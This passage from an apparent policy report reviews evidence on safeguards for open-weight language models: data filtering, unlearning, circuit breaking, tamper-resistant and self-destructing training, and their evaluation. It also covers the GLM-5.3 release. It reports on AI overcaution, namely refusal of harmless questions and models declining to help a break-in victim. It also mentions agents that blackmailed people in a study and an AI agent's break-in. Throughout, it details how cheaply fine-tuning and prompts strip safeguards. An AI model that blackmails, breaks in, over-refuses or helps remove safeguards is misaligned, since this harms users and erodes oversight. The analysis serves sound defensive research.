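Maiwald and colleagues base their estimate for *Deep Ignorance* on the attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran. One full run of 10,000 steps took close to ten hours on an H200, a newer Nvidia chip, or about $50 at $5 an hour. Casper and colleagues report that the best defences added after training last several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. At the same rate, 300 steps would cost $1.50. Filtering therefore raised the computing cost from perhaps a dollar or two to about $50. That is a large relative improvement, but $50 is no obstacle for most adults in rich countries. The true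 figure may be somewhat higher, since O'Brien and colleagues say their models resisted 10,000 steps, whereas Maiwald and colleagues treat that number as enough to restore what the filter had removed.

The amount of text an attacker needs varies far more between studies.

| Study | Largest model | Subject removed | Tokens needed to undo filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion parameters | Viral proteins | 0.8 to 1.3 billion |
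| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Biological threats (stand-in) | About 300 million or more |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | 85 to 92 million |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Medicine | 0.1 million |

These figures come from different tests, so they don't show which filter works best. Glarou and Jaggi asked when a model could predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size, and a small unfiltered model that has read relatively little medicine is easy to match. They also used the fastest attack they could find for each model. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the model could answer hard questions, which requires more than familiarity with the vocabulary.

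Computing costs little in every row, so any real barrier must come from the need for data and skill. The WMDP paper reports spending over $200,000 on its documents and questions. O'Brien and colleagues infer that good training data could require tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert time. They did not publish the documents their filter removed, presumably because doing so would have saved an attacker most of that expense and effort.

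How hard it is for an attacker to recover the filtered data depends on the subject. It is easy for protein models, because most viral protein sequences are in public databases. It is probably harder for text, because the attacker has to know which papers matter. But most training data comes from the public internet, so an attacker can usually find what the filter removed. Nobody has measured how good the data must be for an attack to work, and Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether obtaining data is a meaningful bottleneck.

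The skill barrier keeps out fewer people than it seems to. O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run 10,000. A would-be poisoner with no technical background can't do either, but if one capable person restores the knowledge and uploads the model, anyone can download it. Filtering therefore gives the most protection while no such copy exists or copies are hard to find.

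Even so, an extra obstacle is useful if it takes little computing to add. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* requires less than 1% more computing, and it stops a curious or angry person from getting answers by asking the model or by stripping out its refusals. Such people probably outnumber those who can assemble a specialist dataset.

### Whether it works on much larger models

The best open-weight models have around a trillion parameters, about 145 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. The trend across small models is encouraging. Rathi and Radford (up to 1.8 billion parameters), Maiwald and colleagues (up to 3 billion), and Roland and colleagues (up to 5 billion) all found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size.

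The compute needed for recovery also rose with size in the protein models, from under half an exaFLOP at 150 million parameters to a little over 4 at 650 million and 14 to 24 at 3 billion. If it kept rising in proportion to size, undoing the filter on a trillion-parameter model would cost between about $15,000 and $26,000. But three sizes of protein model are weak evidence for a 300-fold extrapolation to chatbots. Many of the largest models also use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which would make undoing the filter cheaper.

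There are good reasons to expect filtering to work less well at scale. Larger models learn more from each example, so they may need fewer missed documents to learn a subject. Rathi and Radford suggest that filtering might therefore become less effective again beyond some size. Filters also miss more text in bigger training sets. If one in a thousand of Qwen2.5-72B's 18 trillion training tokens concerned a dangerous subject, and a filter caught 98% of those, 360 million dangerous tokens would still get through. That is more than O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their models, although a model probably learns less from scattered text than from concentrated training on the subject.

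The only published result from a large model is discouraging. OpenAI reduced the amount of biology-related data when it trained gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues expected this to make the model worse at biology than o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability that was trained without the reduction. But gpt-oss was about as good at biology as its general ability would predict. They concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins". On the positive side, they noted that attackers might not gain much by adding biology data to gpt-oss.

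Casper and colleagues think differences between the filters may explain why OpenAI's results differed from those in *Deep Ignorance*. OpenAI reduced the biology data and may have left plenty in, whereas O'Brien and colleagues removed every document that contained two of their keywords. Without knowing how much OpenAI removed, nobody outside the company can tell whether the method failed or the filter removed too little. A developer may discover that a filter removed too little only after a long training run, and then has to start again.

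Current training methods give models other ways to acquire the filtered knowledge. A developer that trains a model on a stronger model's answers has to filter those answers too. Models can also infer things that no single document spells out, and Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether harmless data can combine to give a model a dangerous ability. None of the small filtered models went through the long reinforcement learning that now makes models good at reasoning, so they were unlikely to work out what the filter had removed.

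Comparing two large models, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, would settle much of this if both received the same later training and faced the same attacks. Only a company that trains large models could afford the experiment.

### Which subjects a developer can remove

Filtering removes facts better than it removes behaviour. Some researchers who filtered out toxic text found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful replies. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs no precise knowledge to be rude or to go along with a bad request. Laboratory protocols are easier to filter out because their details appear in relatively few documents. Casper and colleagues make a similar distinction, and add that filtering works for whole fields of science but has failed for narrower topics.

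That makes it hard to remove only the dangerous part of a field. The knowledge needed to make a vaccine overlaps with the knowledge needed to make a weapon, and a filter broad enough to last will remove some of both. Maiwald and colleagues found the trade-off milder in protein models. Removing only viruses that infect humans, about 0.1% of the sequences, had nearly two-thirds of the effect of removing all viruses and their close relatives, 4.8% of the sequences. The loss fell mostly on the removed families. A developer could therefore leave out a short list of viruses and keep the rest, though any dangerous family missing from the list would stay in the model.

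Among the CBRNE subjects, biology has by far the most evidence on filtering and is probably where filtering would help most. Nuclear physics also looks separable from a model's other knowledge, since Roland and colleagues confined it to a module without much damage to the rest of the model. But removing it would do little for safety, because the main obstacle to building nuclear and radiological weapons is obtaining the material.

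Chemistry is probably harder to filter. Toxicology, pesticides, drug development and industrial safety all discuss dangerous compounds for good reasons, and a keyword list would catch much of that text. None of these experiments filtered out only text about chemical weapons and then measured the effect on useful chemistry. Shilov and colleagues' strict filter removed chemistry as a whole, along with medicine and environmental science, and their model became noticeably worse at predicting text in those fields.

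Explosives may be the topic least suited to filtering. Mining manuals, military histories, chemistry lessons and crime novels all mention them, so a thorough filter would have to remove material on many ordinary subjects. A filter that spared this material would miss much of the detail useful to an attacker, who could also easily find instructions and paste them into the prompt.

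## Safeguards added after training

Filtering has to happen before pretraining, the expensive part of building a model. Once a model is finished, the developer can only change its weights directly. This takes far less computing, and researchers have proposed dozens of methods. Most of those that others have tested failed quickly.

### Why refusals come off easily

To teach a model to refuse, a developer fine-tunes it on harmful requests paired with polite refusals. This changes how the model responds to such requests but doesn't remove the knowledge needed to answer them, which it learned in pretraining. Someone who wants the answers only needs to weaken the refusals, and that takes very little data. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) reports that in 2023 researchers undid the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune, using ten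 harmful examples and less than $0.20.

Refusal training also makes models less helpful to honest users. Wang and colleagues found that a version of Meta's Llama 2 refused 24% of test questions that sounded alarming but were harmless.

### Scrambling the activations

Unlearning targets the knowledge itself. The developer needs a collection of documents on the dangerous subject and another of ordinary text. In RMU, the method that Rathi and Radford compared with filtering, training pushes the model's activations (the numbers that each layer computes and passes to the next) towards random noise on the dangerous documents. On ordinary text, training keeps the activations where they were. When the dangerous subject comes up, the later layers receive no useful information, and the model's answers become guesses.

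Circuit breaking trains a model on examples of harmful requests and answers. It turns the model's activations on these examples at right angles to their original direction, so that a harmful answer becomes incoherent as the model writes it. Latent adversarial training pushes the activations towards harmful behaviour during training and adjusts the weights until the model behaves safely despite the push. Developers can combine this method with unlearning.

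*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared eight such methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. Each method used 1,600 excerpts about dangerous biology and up to 1,600 from Wikipedia. The researchers then attacked the resulting models with five kinds of prompt and six kinds of tampering. The table gives scores on WMDP-Bio, where guessing earns 25%, and on two tests of ordinary ability.

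| Method | WMDP-Bio before attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering | General knowledge (MMLU) | Conversation (MT-Bench, out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 64% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 59% | 6.8 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 60% | 7.1 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 61% | 7.6 |
| Tamper-resistant training (TAR) | 28% | 29% | 36% | 54% | 1.2 |

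Circuit breaking resists prompt attacks well but is vulnerable to changes in the weights. The best prompt attack raised the model's score by two points, while tampering brought it back to within five points of the undefended model's. Circuit breaking is therefore a sensible choice for a company that hosts a model and keeps the weights private. Che and colleagues found that 16 steps of fine-tuning could undo leading unlearning methods, and that adding latent adversarial training to RMU didn't help.

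They also gave each method a single score, equal to the loss in dangerous knowledge minus the loss in ordinary ability, divided by the largest possible loss in dangerous knowledge. Circuit breaking removed 44 of a possible 45 points of dangerous knowledge and one point of ordinary ability, so it scored (44 − 1)/45, or 0.96, the best of the eight. TAR scored 0.09. But the score doesn't account for tampering, so someone who used it to choose a defence for open-weight models would pick circuit breaking, which barely works for them.

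### Training against a simulated attacker

Unlearning and circuit breaking take no account of what an attacker will do to the weights after release. Tampering Attack Resistance, or TAR, does. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues introduced it in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). The developer looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ₁ × average of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L_retain(θ)

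attack(θ) means the weights after a simulated attacker has fine-tuned them. L_TR is low if the attacked model is still useless on the dangerous subject, and the average covers several kinds of simulated attack. L_retain is low if the model predicts ordinary text well and its activations on that text stay close to what they were before this training. The two λs weight these two goals, and Tamirisa and colleagues used 4 and 1 for biology.

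The problem has two levels because the developer chooses θ, but the result depends on what an attacker then does with it. The training goes round in a loop:

1. Start with a model that has already been through ordinary unlearning.
2. Copy the weights and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
3. Measure how confidently the copy predicts dangerous text, and calculate the change in weights that would make it less certain.
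4. Apply this change to the original weights, together with one that preserves ordinary ability.
5. Throw away the copy and return to step 2, for 750 rounds in all.

In step 4, TAR approximates the correction to the starting weights by reusing the one it calculated for the copy. An exact calculation would have to trace how every starting weight influenced the whole simulated attack, which may not be feasible for a large model. When Tamirisa and colleagues chose L_TR to make the attacker's error as large as possible, the simulated attacker struggled for a few steps and then recovered. Choosing L_TR to make the attacker's predictions as uncertain as possible eventually held the attacker back throughout the simulated attack.

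TAR did far better than any earlier method in its developers' own tests. Across 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long, the TAR model averaged 35% on WMDP's biology questions, compared with 65% for RMU. On the chemistry questions it averaged 27%, compared with 48% for the undefended model. This is one of the few results on restricting chemical knowledge, though the undefended model had much less knowledge of chemistry than of biology to begin with.

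TAR also lowered the model's accuracy on other subjects by an average of 10.6 points, from about 68% to 57%. It was less effective at preserving refusals than at restricting knowledge. After tampering, 64% of harmful requests succeeded, compared with 73% for a model with ordinary refusal training.

### Models that break when retrained

A developer could instead let the attacker's training take effect, but make it ruin the model. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues proposed this in *Self-Destructing Models* (2022). They aimed to raise the data, computing and skill an attacker needs until starting from scratch looks more attractive. They demonstrated it on a small language model that could still learn to classify people's professions from text but mostly failed to learn to identify their gender.

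Wang and colleagues built a version for chatbots called SEAM. It starts with 4,000 harmful questions and answers, refusals of the same questions written by GPT-4o, and 4,000 ordinary instructions. Training minimises

L_unlearn + α × L_refuse + β × cos(g_harm, g_ordinary)

Each g is the gradient for one kind of text. The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Lowering it makes any step that improves harmful answers damage ordinary ones. L_unlearn makes the model start out worse at harmful answers, so an attacker needs more steps and damages ordinary answers more in the process. L_refuse teaches the model to refuse and keeps it stable.

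Before an attack, SEAM lowered the model's average accuracy on four standard tests only slightly, from 51.6% to 50.8%. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on types of harm that SEAM had not covered. After the harshest of five attacks, an undefended model had a harmfulness score of 77.5% and ordinary accuracy of 48.9%. The SEAM model had a harmfulness score of 0% and ordinary accuracy of 26.6%, because the fine-tuning had damaged it too badly for it to be harmful or useful.

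Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness passes 10% while its accuracy stays above 30%. One of the five attacks narrowly met that definition, with 11.7% harmfulness and 49.7% accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that future attacks might be designed to preserve the model's abilities, and that nobody has tried SEAM on very large models. A ruined model is very hard to repair, but the attacker can download the original again, so self-destruction is only a small setback.

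### How the claims held up

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) retested TAR and a second defence, RepNoise, which turns a model's activations on harmful material into noise. An earlier version of the TAR paper had claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. The RepNoise paper had reported that its model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

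Qi and colleagues repeated each test five times using the original models and code. The published results fell within the range they found, but that range was very wide. In the highest-scoring runs, TAR's biology score rose above 60%, close to the model's score before any unlearning, and models protected by RepNoise were in several cases almost as harmful as an undefended model. The lost abilities also returned in tests that never supplied the missing material again. They must have remained in the weights, so "unlearning" overstates what these methods do.

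More training is usually enough to overcome a defence. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) tested six defences on four open-weight models, running the same attack for 3,375 steps at three intensities. In all 72 runs, the model ended up more harmful than at release, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Llama-3.1 at the highest intensity, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one at 0.528.

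One defence, VAA, did hold on one model, Zephyr, where harmfulness never passed 0.069. But even before the attack, Zephyr answered only 42.5% of ordinary test questions correctly with VAA, compared with 66.4% without it. Two of the six defences were self-destructing designs, though SEAM was not one of them. When Zephyr was defended with one of these, CTRAP, the attack raised harmfulness from 0.028 to 0.521 but lowered ordinary accuracy only from 57.4% to 50.1%, so the model did not self-destruct.

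Zloczower and colleagues think the defences share a flaw. Each is designed for a limited attacker, such as one who makes small changes to the weights or trains for a few steps, and nothing ensures that it will hold against a stronger one. The developer has to choose a defence before release, and the attacker can then decide how long to train.

Casper and colleagues describe a similar pattern more widely. They write that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while independent tests find that the best defences withstand several hundred training steps. The gap is a little smaller than it sounds because each step usually processes a batch of examples. At 32 examples a step, 300 steps would cover 9,600 examples. For TAR, both figures are in steps. It was reported to withstand 5,000, but Qi and colleagues overcame it in no more than 1,000.

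*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) examines whether a released model can resist learning a chosen ability later while staying useful for everything else. That would be valuable alongside filtering, which fine-tuning can undo.

### TamperBench

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far. It covers 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a published defence built in. It tests each model against nine kinds of tampering, some imitating a malicious user and others an innocent user whose fine-tuning accidentally weakens the safeguards.

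For each combination of model and attack, a program tried 40 settings. The team kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by no more than 10%. Without this limit, an attack that made the model comply with every request but destroyed its knowledge would count as a success. Another model graded each answer to a harmful request on a scale from 0 to 1, based on how fully, specifically and convincingly it complied.

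All 21 models ended above 0.74 under their worst attacks. Undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Of the five published defences, TAR did best, cutting Llama's worst result from 0.88 to 0.76. But the TAR model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the original. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

CRL, an extension of circuit breaking, was next. It kept the 45% but hardly helped against malicious attacks, with a worst result of 0.87. It offered some protection against accidents, with an average harmfulness of 0.26 after innocent fine-tuning, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. The other three, including ordinary circuit breaking and latent adversarial training, generally failed to reduce harmfulness after tampering.

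Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models. On two of the models, four of the defences, including CRL, left the average under malicious attack within 0.04 of the undefended model's. Two others cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from 38–46% to 7–9%, about the level of guessing, and the average under attack was still 0.70 or higher. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

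Larger models were no tougher. In a smaller set of tests, Qwen3-32B reached 0.88 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93.

TamperBench measures a model's willingness to help, and a model can be willing without being competent. Its tests also didn't cover models trained on filtered data. The results are therefore strong evidence that refusals don't survive tampering, but the tests by Che and colleagues and by Qi and colleagues are more informative about dangerous knowledge.

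### What a fair test needs

Qi and colleagues use the example of safes, where a TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating does not cover longer attacks or different tools. A claim about a defended model needs to be just as precise about the attacker's data, computing and methods. Showing how harmfulness changes as the attacker's resources grow, compared with an undefended model under the same attack, is even more informative.

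A test should also include several types of attack and report the worst result. In the earlier version of the TAR paper, which Qi and colleagues examined, 20 of the 28 biology attacks were variations on one approach, and the headline figure was an average. An average is useful to a developer worried about accidents, but an attacker can try all 28 attacks, so the defence fails if even one of them works.

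Tests that cover only a few subjects can easily miss a safeguard's side effects. Qi and colleagues found that the second version of the TAR model overreacted to harmless biology questions, did worse on a wider range of tasks, and complied with some harmful requests that the original model would have refused. A multiple-choice score may not show the overreaction, though a biology student using the model would quickly notice it.

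People other than the inventors should run the test, since inventors have little reason to keep looking for an attack that works. Outsiders can do this only if the inventors publish the defended model, as the TAR and RepNoise teams did. Companies disclose less. Casper and colleagues looked at the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025. None mentioned tamper-resistant training, and only the report for OpenAI's gpt-oss included results from tampering tests. Some companies may do more than they report. But a method that lowers accuracy by ten points and might not work is hard to recommend to a developer competing on benchmark scores.

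### Whom a partial defence stops

Ordinary refusal training already stops casual misusers, who type a dangerous question into a model and give up if it refuses. A tougher defence helps mainly by surviving fine-tuning that weakens refusals by accident, because many people use copies that someone else has fine-tuned for an innocent purpose. The evidence here is more encouraging. When Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster against a weak attack, in which only 2% of the training data was harmful, harmfulness afterwards fell from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model and from 0.56 to 0.41 on another. Booster did almost nothing against a full-strength attack.

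A skilled individual can remove a defence that lasts a few hundred fine-tuning steps for perhaps a dollar or two of computing. Such defences protect people because few would-be attackers have this skill. If one in 20 of those who wanted to misuse a model could fine-tune it, a defence that always failed against fine-tuning would still stop the other 19, provided they couldn't find an altered copy.

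A funded group can hire someone with the skill, so none of these defences would delay it for long.

### One altered copy is enough

People who don't remove a model's safeguards themselves can usually find a copy from someone who has. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that many of these versions are openly available on Hugging Face. Altered open-weight image models are now the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

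Once somebody publishes a copy of the model with the safeguard undone, other people can use it without the money or skill needed to undo the safeguard themselves. If undoing it cost $50 and 10,000 people download the copy, the cost averages half a cent per person.

A defence therefore has to hold against everyone who might publish a copy, most of whom have no interest in weapons. Suppose 100 people can strip a model's safeguards, and each has a 1% chance of doing so and uploading the result. The chance of at least one upload is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. With 1,000 such people, it is practically certain. If stripping the safeguards cost $50 instead of $2, these numbers would hardly change. A cost of $50,000 might lower them, because few hobbyists would spend that much on something they give away.

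This also makes it more useful to remove dangerous knowledge from a model than to strengthen its refusals. Many people, including novelists and security researchers, want models that never refuse, so volunteers will keep making them. Far fewer people have an innocent reason to restore a model's knowledge of biological weapons, and a hosting site has a much clearer case for deleting a model that has had it restored. If removing the knowledge worked, a volunteer who stripped out the refusals would be publishing a model that still lacked the information needed to help build such weapons. The methods in this section don't achieve that yet, because the knowledge is still in the weights and can return when the refusals are removed.

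## How outside research reaches released models

Outside researchers can invent a safeguard, but only a developer can build it into a model before publishing the weights. For their research to reach released models, they have to be able to do it without access to the most capable models, and a company that publishes weights then has to use it.

### Research without a frontier model

Anthropic and OpenAI have argued that good safety research depends on frontier models. In 2026 a contributor to the forum LessWrong checked this claim against 521 papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025, taken from three annual reviews of technical AI safety. The contributor used a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to score how far each one's central result depended on frontier models. The model scored 477 of them from 1 to 4 and found too little evidence to score the other 44.

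| Score | Meaning | All 477 | The 96 most cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | The work needed no AI model, or weaker models were enough | 64.4% | 44.8% |
| 3 | Stronger models helped, but the result also held on weaker ones | 32.9% | 47.9% |
| 4 | The result depended on a frontier model | 2.7% | 7.3% |

A study that tests frontier models can still score 3 if it finds the same effect in a weaker model. A study of whether AI agents would blackmail people included o3 and Claude Opus 4, but it scored 3 because the weaker DeepSeek-R1 also blackmailed people, in 79% of trials of the main scenario. OpenAI's work on deliberative alignment, in which a model reasons about safety rules before answering, scored 4 because it showed the effect only in o1, a frontier model at the time.

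Only 13 papers scored 4, but seven of those were among the most cited. Frontier labs contributed to 36.3% of the papers with known affiliations and 52.0% of the highly cited ones. About 30% of the labs' papers were highly cited, compared with 16% of everyone else's. The labs may do better research, or people may pay more attention to famous companies. Even so, 47.3% of the labs' papers scored 1 or 2, so much of their published work didn't need their best models either.

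The 2.7% figure looks fairly reliable. When the contributor rescored 100 papers with instructions slanted one way and then the other, the share scoring 4 never rose above 5%. The line between 2 and 3 is much less reliable. The contributor scored ten papers by hand, and only five of those scores matched the language model's, though the rest differed by one point and none of the disagreements involved a 4.

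A count like this can't include studies that outsiders never attempted because they lacked access, or work that labs keep private, which is where research that needs a frontier model is most likely to be. A low score also doesn't mean that a method works. A paper on latent adversarial training scored 2 because it demonstrated the method on small models, including one with 7 billion parameters, but Hossain and colleagues found that a Llama model with this defence was generally no safer after tampering.

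The need for frontier models also varies by subject. Every theoretical paper scored 1 or 2, as did 86.5% of those on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). Most papers on evaluations scored 3. Research on controlling and monitoring AI systems had the largest share of 4s, at 8.9%, because a weak model has little ability to resist supervision.

For safeguards built into weights, the main obstacle is the cost of computing. Testing a training-data filter requires training a new model, and a Claude subscription doesn't provide the computing power for that. Each 6.9-billion-parameter model that O'Brien and colleagues trained took about 2.3 × 10^22 operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. At $4 an hour for an H100, and with the chip efficiency that Maiwald and colleagues assumed, training one such model costs roughly $75,000.

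A current model costs far more to train. GLM-5.3 uses 40 billion of its 753 billion parameters for each token, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Training a model like that on 18 trillion tokens, as many as Alibaba used for Qwen2.5-72B, would cost about $14 million on the same assumptions. Comparing a filtered model with an unfiltered one would mean training both, which would cost nearly $29 million, not counting salaries or failed runs. Outsiders can develop a filter on small models, but they will usually need a large company to test it on a big model.

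### What researchers gain from open weights

Greenblatt guessed that publishing dangerous models would cause around 100,000 deaths a year in expectation, but also thinks that published weights help outside safety research. With the weights, researchers can fine-tune a model however they like, examine its activations, and study a version that never refuses. AISI says that some safety research, including its own, needs open weights.

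Of the 330 papers in the LessWrong data that tested identifiable models, 25.8% used only open-weight models and 64.2% used both open and closed ones, so nine in ten relied at least partly on open weights. Among the most cited papers, 12.9% used only open models and 72.0% used both.

But research that needs open weights may not need the largest open models. In a 2025 reply to Greenblatt, one commenter wrote that safety researchers had barely used the weights of DeepSeek's R1 and V3, and had mostly worked with much smaller models, such as an 8-billion-parameter version distilled from R1. If so, companies could publish small models and keep the biggest ones private, and researchers would lose very little until small models became dangerous too.

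Others in the discussion pointed out that researchers did use Llama models with 70 billion parameters, which could come quite close to the frontier, and expected larger models to become more popular as the tools improved. The experiments on safeguards mostly support the commenter's view, since Hossain and colleagues ran their main comparison on models with up to 8 billion parameters. Large models are hard for a small research group to work with. Even at one byte per parameter, GLM-5.3 fills the memory of ten H100s before training starts.

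The case for publishing large models is stronger when it rests on testing what those models can do. CAISI and AISI could run GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 themselves. A university group with enough hardware can repeat or challenge such tests without the developer's permission.

Greenblatt's argument also depends on how much access closed labs give outside safety researchers to their models, since published weights would add much less if that access were better. Greenblatt also expects releases to become harmful on balance once a model can substantially speed up AI research, perhaps by making algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast.

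### What developers have disclosed

OpenAI has disclosed more than other developers about how it prepared for misuse of an open-weight model. Its reports on gpt-oss cover both the reduction in biology training data and the worst-case tests. OpenAI, a frontier lab, has less reason to take these precautions for a closed model.

Meta and Mistral, the two best-known Western publishers of weights before gpt-oss, had disclosed much less by the summer of 2025. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, noted that Meta had a safety framework but had published no assessment of its most advanced open models against it. The framework didn't commit Meta to publishing one. Mistral had only a framework for screening what users type, and no further testing of what its models could do. Such screening doesn't protect downloaded copies.

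The open-weight models from Google DeepMind and xAI were below the frontier in 2025, so those companies' filtering decisions mattered less for the most dangerous abilities. But small models will eventually be as capable as today's largest.

Less evidence is available about the Chinese companies whose open-weight models now lead. Petropoulos and colleagues observed that DeepSeek and Alibaba published no evaluations comparable to OpenAI's. GLM-5.2's results on CAISI's biology questions suggest that Z.ai may be among the more careful of the group. The American and British institutes' joint test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 covered hacking, so it does not show what Moonshot did about biology.

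Some companies may filter their training data more than they say, since they have little to gain from telling competitors or attackers what they left out. But outsiders can't check a safeguard they don't know about, and other developers can't copy it. Judging by the ten technical reports that Casper and colleagues read, very little outside research on tamper resistance had reached released models.

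### The release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that the company wanted time to finish its security assessments and strengthen the safeguards. A few partners got the model first, and Z.ai reserved the model's most sensitive cybersecurity functions for verified users in a "trusted access" programme. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, said this was the first time Wagner knew of that a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as the reason for a delay.

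Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai reports in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the ability developed faster than the company expected. In Z.ai's tests, the model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2.

The card also confirms that the two models share a base, so all of the improvement came from training after pretraining. That makes it harder to filter out hacking skills, because even if Z.ai had removed every document about exploits from its pretraining data, the model could have learned much of the skill later by trial and error. This is less of a problem in biology, because a program can't score most laboratory work.

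According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai said it had added screening for risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to make the model reject malicious tasks. Only the training changes the weights, and the other two protect only Z.ai's hosted service. Z.ai acknowledged on X that it wouldn't be able to control how people used or modified GLM-5.3 after publishing it, Axios reported.

Zhipu released the weights of GLM-5.3 on the evening of 28 August. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that the licence allows people to run the model locally, fine-tune it and use it commercially. It requires a security review only if an organisation with annual revenue above $10 billion wants to offer GLM-5.3 to others as a service. That condition affects only a few very large companies and would not apply to a criminal running the model on a rented server. Licences are also hard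 to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese groups used Meta's models for military purposes although the licence prohibited it.

Z.ai was less cautious with a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, publishing its weights under the permissive MIT licence while still holding back the full model.

A month after GLM-5.3's full release, Anthropic's researchers reported that its safeguards were weak. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues bypassed them between 64% and 100% of the time using simple techniques. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a blog post about the findings, puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200, though someone who can bypass them with a prompt doesn't need to spend that.

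Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, so an independent replication would be useful. The comparison with Claude is also a little unfair to Z.ai, since Anthropic can protect a closed model with classifiers that a downloaded model doesn't have, but it is the right comparison for an attacker choosing between the two. The result also fits independent tests of other open models, in which determined users could usually get past the refusals.

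The release also had benefits. Z.ai offered free security scans to people who maintain open-source software, and said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them rated high or critical severity. Hugging Face had already used GLM-5.2 in July to investigate a break-in by an OpenAI agent after American models declined to help. Because refusals can obstruct victims of an attack as well as attackers, developers have a legitimate reason to limit them.

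*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. Three days after Z.ai's announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with near-leading cyber skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", though he has the same commercial interest as Anthropic.

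Z.ai's precautions focused on hacking. The model card lists results for 16 benchmarks. Three are about finding or exploiting software flaws, and none measures refusals or help with CBRNE weapons. The card doesn't mention removing any dangerous subject from the training data. Two weeks would have been enough time to test the model's knowledge of biology, but far too little to retrain it without that knowledge.

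### Who pays for a filter and who benefits

Filtering training data with a classifier like the one in *Deep Ignorance* would add only about $1.2 million in computing costs to a $139 million training run. The actual cost would probably be lower, because the classifier processes each document once, however large the main model is.

The timing is harder for a company to accept. A developer that learns about a better filter today can't use it until it trains its next base model, and may release several more models from the old one in the meantime. Z.ai, for example, could have kept virology out of GLM-5.3's pretraining only by deciding to do so before it trained GLM-5.2.

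A filter may also make the product worse. Drug companies and hospitals want a model that knows biology, and GPQA Diamond, a public test developers use to compare models, includes biology questions. Before adopting a filter, a commercial developer would want to know how much less useful the model would be to specialists. O'Brien and colleagues didn't measure that, but outside researchers could, with small models and modest budgets.

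A developer pays for a filter and bears any loss of sales, but the people the filter protects live in every country and are mostly not its customers. Greenblatt estimated the expected harm from publishing models that significantly help amateurs make biological weapons at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, assuming $1 million to $10 million per death. Even if this is a hundred times too high, the harm would be at least $1 billion a year, more than 800 times the cost of the filter in the example above. But the developer could reasonably expect to escape blame for an attack, because investigators might never learn which downloaded model the attacker had used.

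A delay like Z.ai's is excellent advertising, because the developer can announce that its model is too good at hacking to publish for two weeks. Releasing a model that knows less virology than a competitor's may do more good, but it is harder to promote.

Small models are the most promising place to start. The commenter who answered Greenblatt argued that filtering virology, or even all of biology, out of a small model would do little harm to a company's business, because customers who care about biology will use its large model anyway. Many small models are for narrow jobs such as coding. Greenblatt goes further, and thinks that any company that releases a model that could substantially help an amateur bioterrorist should at least filter out virology data.

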